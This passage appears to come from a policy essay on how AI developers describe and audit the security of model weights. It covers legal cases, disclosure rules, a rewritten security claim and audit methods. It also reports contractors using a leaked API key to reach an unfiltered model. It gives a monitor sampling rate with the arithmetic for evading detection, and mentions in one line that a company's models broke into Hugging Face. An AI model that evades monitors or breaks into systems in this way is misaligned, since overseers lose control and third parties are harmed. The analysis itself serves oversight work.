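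On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

OpenAI used the more careful wording, "no sign". But the alleged offence involved a hidden microphone, which picks up what people say, so logs of access to the weights would show little about it. Executives might discuss a new training method or a weakness in the company's security, and a spy could want either as much as the weights.

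Logs are also harder to interpret when the suspect works for the company. An outsider's account should never open the weights, so even one log entry showing that it did is alarming. Some engineers open the weights every week as part of their jobs, so the statement "no weights were accessed" would be false for them. Investigators would have to compare each access with the engineer's assigned work, which they can do only if the company recorded the reason for each access as well as the time.

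### A filter that failed without leaving a record

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a failure that did not involve model weights but shows how a company can lose records along with protection. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had used filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without screening that could have caught even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

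The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking dangerous answers and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. The list of flags therefore contained nothing from these platforms during those eleven months, just as it would have if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to try to misuse a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

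This is much better evidence than an empty list of flags, but it still depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude missed. The Next Web's account mentions no human check of the transcripts Claude did not flag. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms.

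A developer might not have the same chance to check afterward whether its weights were stolen. If one setting switched off both the limit on outgoing data and the log of that data, there might be no record to review, and the company could honestly report that it had found no sign of theft. Keeping the log on a separate system with its own settings would help. So would a daily test in which the company sends out a harmless file that should trigger the alarm. A similar test of the biological filters, using a planted question that should have been flagged, would probably have exposed the problem on the first day.

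An outside tip in April 2026 revealed the second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but this access had been possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the flaw could be used to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no filter blocking biological content. Nobody took any model weights, but someone who wanted Mythos Preview's help with a biological weapon would not have needed them.

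## What the law requires of security claims

An AI developer may have to answer to a regulator or a court for a misleading description of how it secures its model weights. In the United States, the law on deceptive practices protects customers, the False Claims Act protects the government as a buyer, and securities law protects investors. California, New York and the EU have added rules specifically for AI developers.

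### Misleading customers

The FTC enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The company doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A literally true statement can break the rule if it leaves a false impression, so the ban can apply to security claims that are true but weaker than they sound.

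The penalties for breaking this rule are limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it did not fine Zoom over its encryption claims.

Claims about model weights also fit the rule less well than Zoom's claim did. A chatbot subscriber may not care whether criminals could copy the model, in which case the claim did not affect their choice. Most people whom a stolen model could harm are not customers. A hospital that has had a model trained on its patients' records has more reason to care, because the weights may reveal parts of those records.

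State attorneys general can sue under similar laws. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that a group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On the same day, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency began the inquiry that summer and is looking for possible consumer protection violations. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public.

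An unnamed source told Curi that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to use its legal powers to question senior executives, and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from some Anthropic executives.

The FTC could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. But agencies send such demands to find out whether anyone broke the law, so the demands are not evidence that either company did. Curi's account does not mention model weights.

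### False security scores in government contracts

Under the False Claims Act, the American government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A contractor that promises security controls, doesn't put them in place and bills the government anyway can owe money even if nobody breaks in. Private citizens who know of such fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. They filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026).

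LOGZONE, a logistics contractor for the US Navy, gave itself a perfect 110 points under the Defense Department's scoring system for protecting sensitive unclassified data. A contractor starts with 110 points and usually loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so its score can fall below zero. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that government auditors gave LOGZONE a negative score in 2024. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says the company knowingly failed to meet the requirements, though no court ruled on the matter.

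In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its business units had not met a defence contract's security requirements, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, worth more than $52 million in total. One involved a genomics company that had for seven years sold federal agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities. The nine settlements made up less than 1% of the $6.8 billion that the government won or settled for under the False Claims Act that year.

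The Act works well in such cases because the contract lists the controls and a government auditor can check them. An AI developer would face the same risk if it sold to the government under a contract with rules on securing model weights and knowingly misreported its compliance. A statement on the developer's public website is not in itself a claim for payment.

### SolarWinds' security statement

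In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose software many government agencies used. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Part of its case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described the company's access controls, password rules and other practices.

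In 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC continue with its claim that the Security Statement was misleading about access controls and passwords. He treated the company's other public statements from before the attack as "nonactionable puffery", according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

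The remaining claim weakened when the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had carried out practices described in the statement, including role-based access and password complexity rules, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) explains. The SEC would also have had to show that the defendants knowingly, recklessly or negligently deceived investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* describes this as particularly hard to prove, because Brown had not drafted the statement and the company had published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

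The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency dropped the case permanently on 20 November "in the exercise of its discretion". No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, so the accusation remains unproven. The facts the SEC accepted don't fully clear the statement either, since a company can have a password rule and fail to apply it on some systems.

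The case still matters to AI developers, because the judge accepted that a document written for customers could mislead investors too.

### Rules for AI developers

None of these laws requires an AI developer to publish a description of its weight security. Three newer sets of rules cover such descriptions, though one of them is voluntary:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
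|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must disclose | To the public, how it protects unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | To EU officials, its defences and the attackers they should stop; to the public, at most a summary |
| Attacker or level | None specified, but the description must cover threats from inside and outside | The same | The developer decides, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders |
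| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | For misleading answers to EU officials, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the EU can enforce the law behind it |

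*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models must describe how they secure the model weights if their annual revenue is above $500 million. An equally capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, whatever a thief could do with it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds.

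Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its practices for protecting "unreleased model weights". Neither law defines "unreleased". It most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, but a developer could take it to mean the weights of models it has not yet launched. On that reading, the framework would not have to cover the weights of models that customers already use.

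A developer that breaks its own framework can also face a penalty. SB 53 was not yet in force in November 2025, when Habryka accused Anthropic of violating its policy. A similar accusation today could interest California's attorney general if it concerned a promise in the framework the company published under the law. The risk of a penalty makes promises in that framework more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to include fewer of them.

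In both states, theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. This leaves a large gap in the reporting duties, because a developer would not have to report a theft under that heading if nobody had yet been harmed. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report to officials within five days of learning that its model was involved.

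Both states cut their planned penalties before finalizing their rules. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The federal government may also try to block the states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

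### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to do this. Developers may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

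A developer that signs the code must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. It then explains to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet that goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. It may not redact this account unless national security law requires it to. But the code doesn't specify how skilled the insiders in the goal must be, so a developer might try to count only those without access to the weights.

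The code also lists specific defences. Developers must keep a register of every device and location where they store weights, limit how many people can reach the weights without a restricted interface, and review permissions at least every six months. Other requirements leave more to the developer's judgement, such as using confidential computing "as appropriate". A developer may also replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same aim, if it explains why.

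The public learns much less than the AI Office. A developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. The code doesn't require the summary to include the Security Goal. A developer could therefore tell officials exactly which attackers it expects to stop but tell the public only that it has strong security.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the European Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

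These powers are greater than those of either state. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Officials also depend on what companies tell them. The European politician Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

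### Why vague claims are legally safer

The case against SolarWinds went forward over its specific statements about passwords and access controls, but not over its vaguer ones. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should publish fewer details.

Suppose a developer publishes ten precise claims, such as "two employees approve every access to the weights", and each has a 3% chance of turning out false within a year. If the chances are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will turn out false. The developer could avoid this risk by publishing only "We take the security of our models extremely seriously".

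Even if California imposed its maximum fine for every false claim in this example, the developer would expect to pay $300,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Investor lawsuits and bad publicity would probably concern the company more. Its security chief may be more worried still, since the SEC sued Brown personally over a statement he had not drafted.

Precise claims have legal advantages too. SolarWinds could defend itself by showing that it had carried out particular practices. Customers may insist on details before they sign a contract. But members of the public who could be harmed by a stolen model have no contract to negotiate, so they get only the details that the developer chooses to publish or the law requires it to disclose.

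### Required wording, safe harbours and audits

Legislators could require every developer to state which attackers its defences should stop and which they might not. Outsiders could then compare developers. The EU code already requires something similar in reports to officials.

However, companies can end up repeating standard wording by rote, like the sentences that hundreds of Delve's draft reports shared. Developers could also interpret the required terms narrowly, as the dispute over "insiders" showed. American companies might object that the Constitution limits what the government can make them say. Courts accept required disclosures more readily when they are purely factual, but whether a system could stop a foreign intelligence service is partly a matter of judgement.

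A safe harbour would protect a developer from penalties if a precise claim turned out to be wrong despite reasonable care, which would make publishing details less risky. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. But the exemption protects vague statements as much as precise ones, so it does little to encourage precision.

Critics can fairly object that safe harbours also protect careless companies, because a developer that never tested its controls may sincerely believe that they work. A narrower safe harbour could protect only claims that name an attacker and cite a recent test, and only if the developer corrects them promptly after learning of a mistake. Regulators would still have to find out when the developer learned of the mistake.

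California has twice considered mandatory audits. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an independent audit every year starting in 2026, according to the California Legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version of SB 53, which became law, requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

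LOGZONE's perfect score is a good argument for audits, because government auditors found that the true score was negative. Opponents cite the cost, the shortage of qualified auditors, the danger of showing more people how a developer protects its weights, and the risk that auditors paid by the developer will be lenient.

As with SOC 2 reports, an audit can only be as demanding as the promises it checks, so the law should first set the wording of security claims and then use audits to check developers' answers. New York may not need another law to do this. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules and consider further publication requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this regulator has been a leader in cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade. From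 January 2027, the office could propose that developers name the attackers they expect to stop.

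## Wording a weight-security claim so that it can be checked

A developer can name the attackers it expects to stop without waiting for a regulator to require it. Zoom, Anthropic and others had problems because of particular words, so a few rules about wording would prevent most of their mistakes.

### Rules from the cases

Zoom told customers that it encrypted their meetings but didn't tell them that its own servers held keys. A developer that says it encrypts its weights should therefore also say who can decrypt them.

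Habryka and Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether a Google executive could count as an insider, because the policy did not settle it. A developer whose model runs on other companies' machines should name those companies and state whether it expects to stop their staff from stealing the weights. Naming them reveals little, since Anthropic already publishes which versions of Claude run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

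The same dispute shows why a developer should define "insider" by access and give an approximate number of people. Habryka's figures ranged from 50 to 3,000, depending on how he read the word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls confusion over whether Anthropic aimed to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights. He thinks the company probably meets the easier goal, which does not cover those employees, even without its limits on outgoing data.

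A term also has to keep the same meaning throughout a document. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists as out of scope "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process the weights. A footnote on the next page defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access or can request temporary access. An engineer who can only request temporary access is therefore out of scope under the footnote, but may be in scope under the list if "sophisticated" has its ordinary meaning there.

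A developer should name the attackers its security claim excludes right next to the claim. In 2025 Anthropic put its exclusion of engineers in a footnote. In the February report it moved the exclusion into the main text but left the definition of the excluded group in a footnote, so a reader who skips the footnote may picture a highly skilled spy instead of any engineer with routine access. The phrase "engineers who can open the weights" would have been clearer and hardly longer.

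Anthropic's "minor revision" of May 2025 shows why a developer should date its claims and log every change along with its effect, such as how many people the change removed from the claim's scope. Anthropic publicly lists its policy versions, with marked-up copies for several. As of May 2026 it listed no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the detailed list of attackers. One sentence in the log could have recorded that removal, even if a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable.

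A SOC 2 badge looks the same whatever the auditor tested. A developer should therefore say who did the testing, what they tested, what access they had and what they found. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example, though it is not about weight theft. METR discloses that Anthropic gave it non-public material, and finds that the company's report does not adequately support its own conclusion.

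### A vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose an AI developer called Fenwick says on its website, "Our model weights are protected by industry-leading security." Nobody could show that this is false. Even if thieves took the weights, Fenwick could reply that its rivals' security was no better.

"Our model weights" could mean any copy of any model. Fenwick's security team lists the copies and finds Fenwick-3, the newest model, on the servers that handle user requests, in backups and among training checkpoints. All of these copies have the same controls. Older models are on research machines with weaker controls, so the team limits the claim to Fenwick-3.

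The word "protected" doesn't specify what the weights are protected from. The team has worked on theft but has never examined whether an intruder could alter the weights, so the claim covers only theft. The team then counts the employees who can decrypt the weights. It expects about 60 but finds 140, because many people kept their permissions when they changed jobs. It revokes access for 80 employees, so writing the claim improves Fenwick's security before anyone outside reads it.

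Fenwick's claim covers an attack by ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, which is part of RAND's description of SL3. Fenwick cannot claim SL3 itself, because that level also covers employees with significant access, and Fenwick does not expect to stop the 60 employees who can decrypt the weights. Its cloud provider, Northcloud, reports that about 300 Northcloud staff can physically reach the machines. Fenwick has no evidence that it could stop them either, so the claim excludes both groups.

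The choice of verb also affects whether a claim can be checked. "We designed our security to stop criminals" would still be true after criminals had stolen the model, because it only describes an intention. Fenwick writes "we expect to stop", which a theft would prove wrong.

The team deletes "industry-leading", since it does not know how good its rivals' defences are, and describes a test instead. The new statement reads:

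> As of 1 November 2026, we expect to stop two groups from stealing the weights of Fenwick-3: outside criminals and corporate spies (up to ten professionals with several months and $1 million), and employees who cannot decrypt the weights. We do not expect to stop intelligence services, the 60 employees who can decrypt the weights, or the roughly 300 Northcloud staff who can reach the machines. This statement covers every copy of Fenwick-3, including backups and training checkpoints, in our own data centre and at Northcloud. It does not cover older models or tampering. In September and October 2026, six testers from Harrow Security spent eight weeks trying to steal a dummy file that we stored and guarded like the weights. They began with an ordinary employee's laptop and account, and failed. They did not test Northcloud's machines. We will renew or withdraw this statement by 1 May 2027, and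 we list all changes below.

An auditor could disprove this statement by finding 90 people with permission to decrypt the weights, or a backup that the company left out of its count. A journalist could ask Harrow Security whether the test took place as described.

Fenwick's new statement sounds worse than the old one because it mentions about 360 people the company does not expect to stop. A customer might prefer a rival that still advertises "industry-leading security". Large customers could prevent this by asking every developer for the same details.

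### Public, reviewer-only and internal details

Fenwick can sort the details behind its statement by asking whether outsiders need them to judge the claim and whether a thief could act on them:

| Subject | Public | Reviewer only | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Which models and kinds of copy the claim covers | The full register of copies and their locations | Server addresses and storage paths |
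| People who can decrypt | How many, and in what kinds of job | Each role's permissions, and how the company counted | Names, except when a reviewer checks a sample |
| Cloud providers | Their names, and whether the company expects to stop their staff | Relevant contract terms, and the providers' own counts | Floor plans and guards' schedules |
| Limits on outgoing data | That a limit exists, and which systems it covers | The limit, and every exception to it | Current alarm settings |
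| Exceptions to other controls | Which controls have any | What each exception allows, and why | The accounts that use them |
| Tests | Who tested, when, with what access and result | The full report, including unfixed weaknesses | Working attack code and passwords |

The middle column is useful only if the reviewer can publish a verdict, including on whether the company withheld too much. Anthropic has tried this with its reports on other risks. For a 2025 pilot report, it showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

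Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a procedure for this. The company discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. In a full external review, at least one outside reviewer sees every section, redacted only as needed for legal reasons. The policy requires this review when a report covers models above the threshold for automating AI research and withholds so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review of any report, but that review may be private or cover only some sections.

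The policy also requires reviewers to be experts in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it should give the appendix on weight security to one who has worked on network and physical security.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Before that, it promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter limits as the company grew. Two hundred readers are still enough for someone to notice if the public version leaves a false impression, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

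### Whether precision helps attackers

Developers already publish details that would be more useful to a thief than anything in Fenwick's statement, which weakens the objection a security team might raise that the statement reveals too much.

In October 2024 Anthropic described 17 groups of security measures that it planned or already had in place for ASL-3. They included sweeps of its offices for listening devices and decoy model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them. Publishing the plan for decoys may even help the defence, because a thief who knows about it has to worry that any file might be fake.

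According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the share of internal AI traffic that the company's automated monitors examine, which is 0.2% for one category. If the monitors pick requests at random, someone who sends 100 requests in that category has only about an 18% chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). These monitors mainly look for misbehaving AI models, but an employee who wanted an AI agent's help with a theft could do the same calculation. Fenwick's statement contains no figure from which a thief could calculate the chance of getting caught.

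Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted report, partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is sensible, because readers need to know that the monitoring has gaps, but a description of how to exploit them would mostly help attackers.

The objection is stronger for two of Fenwick's details. If only five people could decrypt the weights, a spy might work out who they were from their job titles, so a company with such a small group should publish a range, such as "fewer than 20". The list of excluded attackers could also tempt a dishonest engineer by revealing that the company does not expect to stop people like them. Fenwick can reduce the temptation by adding, if it is true, that it records every decryption and would probably identify the thief. Anthropic has published a similar exclusion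 since May 2025, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable.

### Precise about the present, flexible about the future

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, has a different worry about precision. He argues that a company that makes a rigid promise about the future has to predict which measures will be worthwhile. If it guesses wrong, staff may follow the letter of the promise and neglect its purpose, or spend their time on the wrong problem.

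His example from weight security is the ASL-3 standard, which led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into limiting outgoing data. He thinks this was a pretty good bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. The old policy also required protection against state-backed thieves at higher capability levels, and he saw no realistic way to achieve that in time without something like a pause in development. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached those levels, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

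Critics reply that flexible promises are worth little. In a comment on the post, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He therefore saw the change as a broken promise, even though the policy had always allowed revisions. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.

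Karnofsky's argument is convincing for promises about the distant future, but it doesn't justify being vague about the present. Fenwick can count the people who can decrypt its weights today without predicting anything. The old Anthropic policy used one list of attackers both to describe the company's current protection and to set requirements for later models, which was likely to cause problems. A developer can avoid this by publishing its claim about the present separately from its plans.

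Fenwick's plan might read: "By July 2027 we aim to reduce the number of employees who can decrypt the weights from 60 to 20. We are moderately confident that we can." If Fenwick only reduces the number to 35, it has missed a goal, but its statement about November 2026 is still true.

A flexible plan is credible only if the company keeps the old wording public. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) does this for the company's safety roadmap, giving the date and target of each version and often how confident the company was. The May 2026 plan for the trial of isolated networks included "commensurate physical security controls", which Anthropic ultimately did not focus on. Because that version is still online, readers can judge whether Anthropic's October verdict of "broadly achieved" is fair.

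The claim about the present also needs prompt corrections. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. A report may describe practices as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so readers could rely on an outdated description for about seven months. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy itself no later than the day it takes effect. Fenwick should update its security statement just as promptly. If it gives 40 more engineers permission to decrypt the weights, it should change "60" to "100" that day.

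## How outside reviewers can test a weight-security claim

An outsider could check the numbers in Fenwick's statement, but only by examining the permission lists, logs and machines inside the company. A reviewer's verdict is therefore worth little until readers know what the company let the reviewer see.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. An AAL measures how much confidence an audit justifies, not how good the company's security is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's defences are poor. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

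| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system from the outside, some internal documents, and a few key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of several systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | Negligence, failures of basic security controls, and broken policies in the areas they examine | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
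| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

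AAL-1 auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. If Fenwick told them that 60 employees could decrypt its weights, they would probably check that its documents gave the same number. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, so they would check the permissions and count the employees for themselves. They could still miss a copy of the weights on a system they didn't sample.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

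Brundage and colleagues found that AI assessments lagged well behind audits in other industries. Most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary customers have. They worked under confidential contracts, tested models at a single point in time and paid little attention to how the company operated. Financial auditors routinely examine a client's sensitive records and internal controls, and food companies test at several stages of production. Brundage and colleagues don't treat these industries as ideals, since auditors failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and too much self-certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

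The auditing mistake most relevant to weight security is to examine a company's well-protected public service and overlook the research systems behind it. The auditors' findings about the public service would be correct, but a thief would target the research systems.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and described its access in unusual detail. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts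 of the report.

Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.)

The redactions were small at first. In 2025 they covered technical details of training and the status of internal research, and METR considered them justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes five redacted passages. Anthropic withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have told the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it only had METR reword one minor point.

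In its May review of the risks of automated research, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions.

METR got much deeper access for two documents it published in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

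METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its deeper access made its verdict better informed but harder for the public to check.

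None of these reviews tested whether a thief could take the weights. METR came closest in its first draft of the March review, where it commented on Anthropic's statement that some protections against insiders covered the weights. METR mostly agreed, but noted that Claude could look for weaknesses in more places than any single employee could. It dropped the comment after Anthropic revised the report. METR has separately tested some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found weaknesses.

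### Finding every copy and everyone who can reach it

Suppose outside reviewers are checking Fenwick's statement about the weights of Fenwick-3. Fenwick gives them its register of copies, but before using it they make their own list from storage bills, backup schedules, the key service's records and the logs of programs that have loaded the model. They also search Fenwick's storage for groups of files of about the right size, since a copy takes up about a terabyte and is hard to miss. If they find a copy missing from the register, they have to check its protection too, because Fenwick's statement covers every copy.

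The team then counts everyone who could get the weights, including people who don't have permission to decrypt them. In this invented example, it confirms Fenwick's figure of 60 employees but also finds seven administrators who could give themselves permission and twelve programmers who could change the program that loads the weights without needing anyone else's approval for the change. The true figure is 79, so Fenwick has to correct its statement or remove those powers. The team also lists every AI agent that runs under one of these 79 people's accounts.

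The team asks the same questions at Northcloud, the cloud provider. Northcloud's figure of 300 covers staff who can physically reach the machines, so it could leave out an administrator who controls them from another city.

### Checking settings and choosing samples

Companies often give auditors screenshots as evidence, but a screenshot shows only one setting on one machine, at a time the company chose. Reviewers should instead get a read-only account for the settings, or watch a Fenwick engineer run a script that the reviewers wrote. The script can cover every machine. If a server supplies an attestation of its software, reviewers should also confirm where the server is, because attackers have forged attestations with cheap equipment.

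The team should then try something that ought to fail, such as using an account without permission to ask the key service to decrypt a dummy file. This test is useful because a rule can look correct on screen while an older rule overrides it.

If Fenwick refuses access without a good reason, the reviewers should report the refusal and count it against the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditing standards in other fields already work this way.

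The reviewers also have to choose their own samples. As with SOC 2 reports, a sample from the company's list of approved requests cannot include a decryption that nobody requested, so reviewers should start from the key service's log. If the log contains 40,000 decryptions, software can compare all of them with the approvals. Reviewers can then investigate every decryption without an approval. They also need to investigate a random selection of the approved ones, because a colleague may have approved a request without understanding it, like Microsoft's digital escorts.

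Interviews need the same care. For its 2025 review, METR wanted to ask staff whether Anthropic's answers to METR's list were accurate. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. Before publishing, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. Fenwick's reviewers should choose interviewees from the full staff list, including people on the night shift, who may know which rules their colleagues ignore.

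### Attack exercises at the company and the cloud provider

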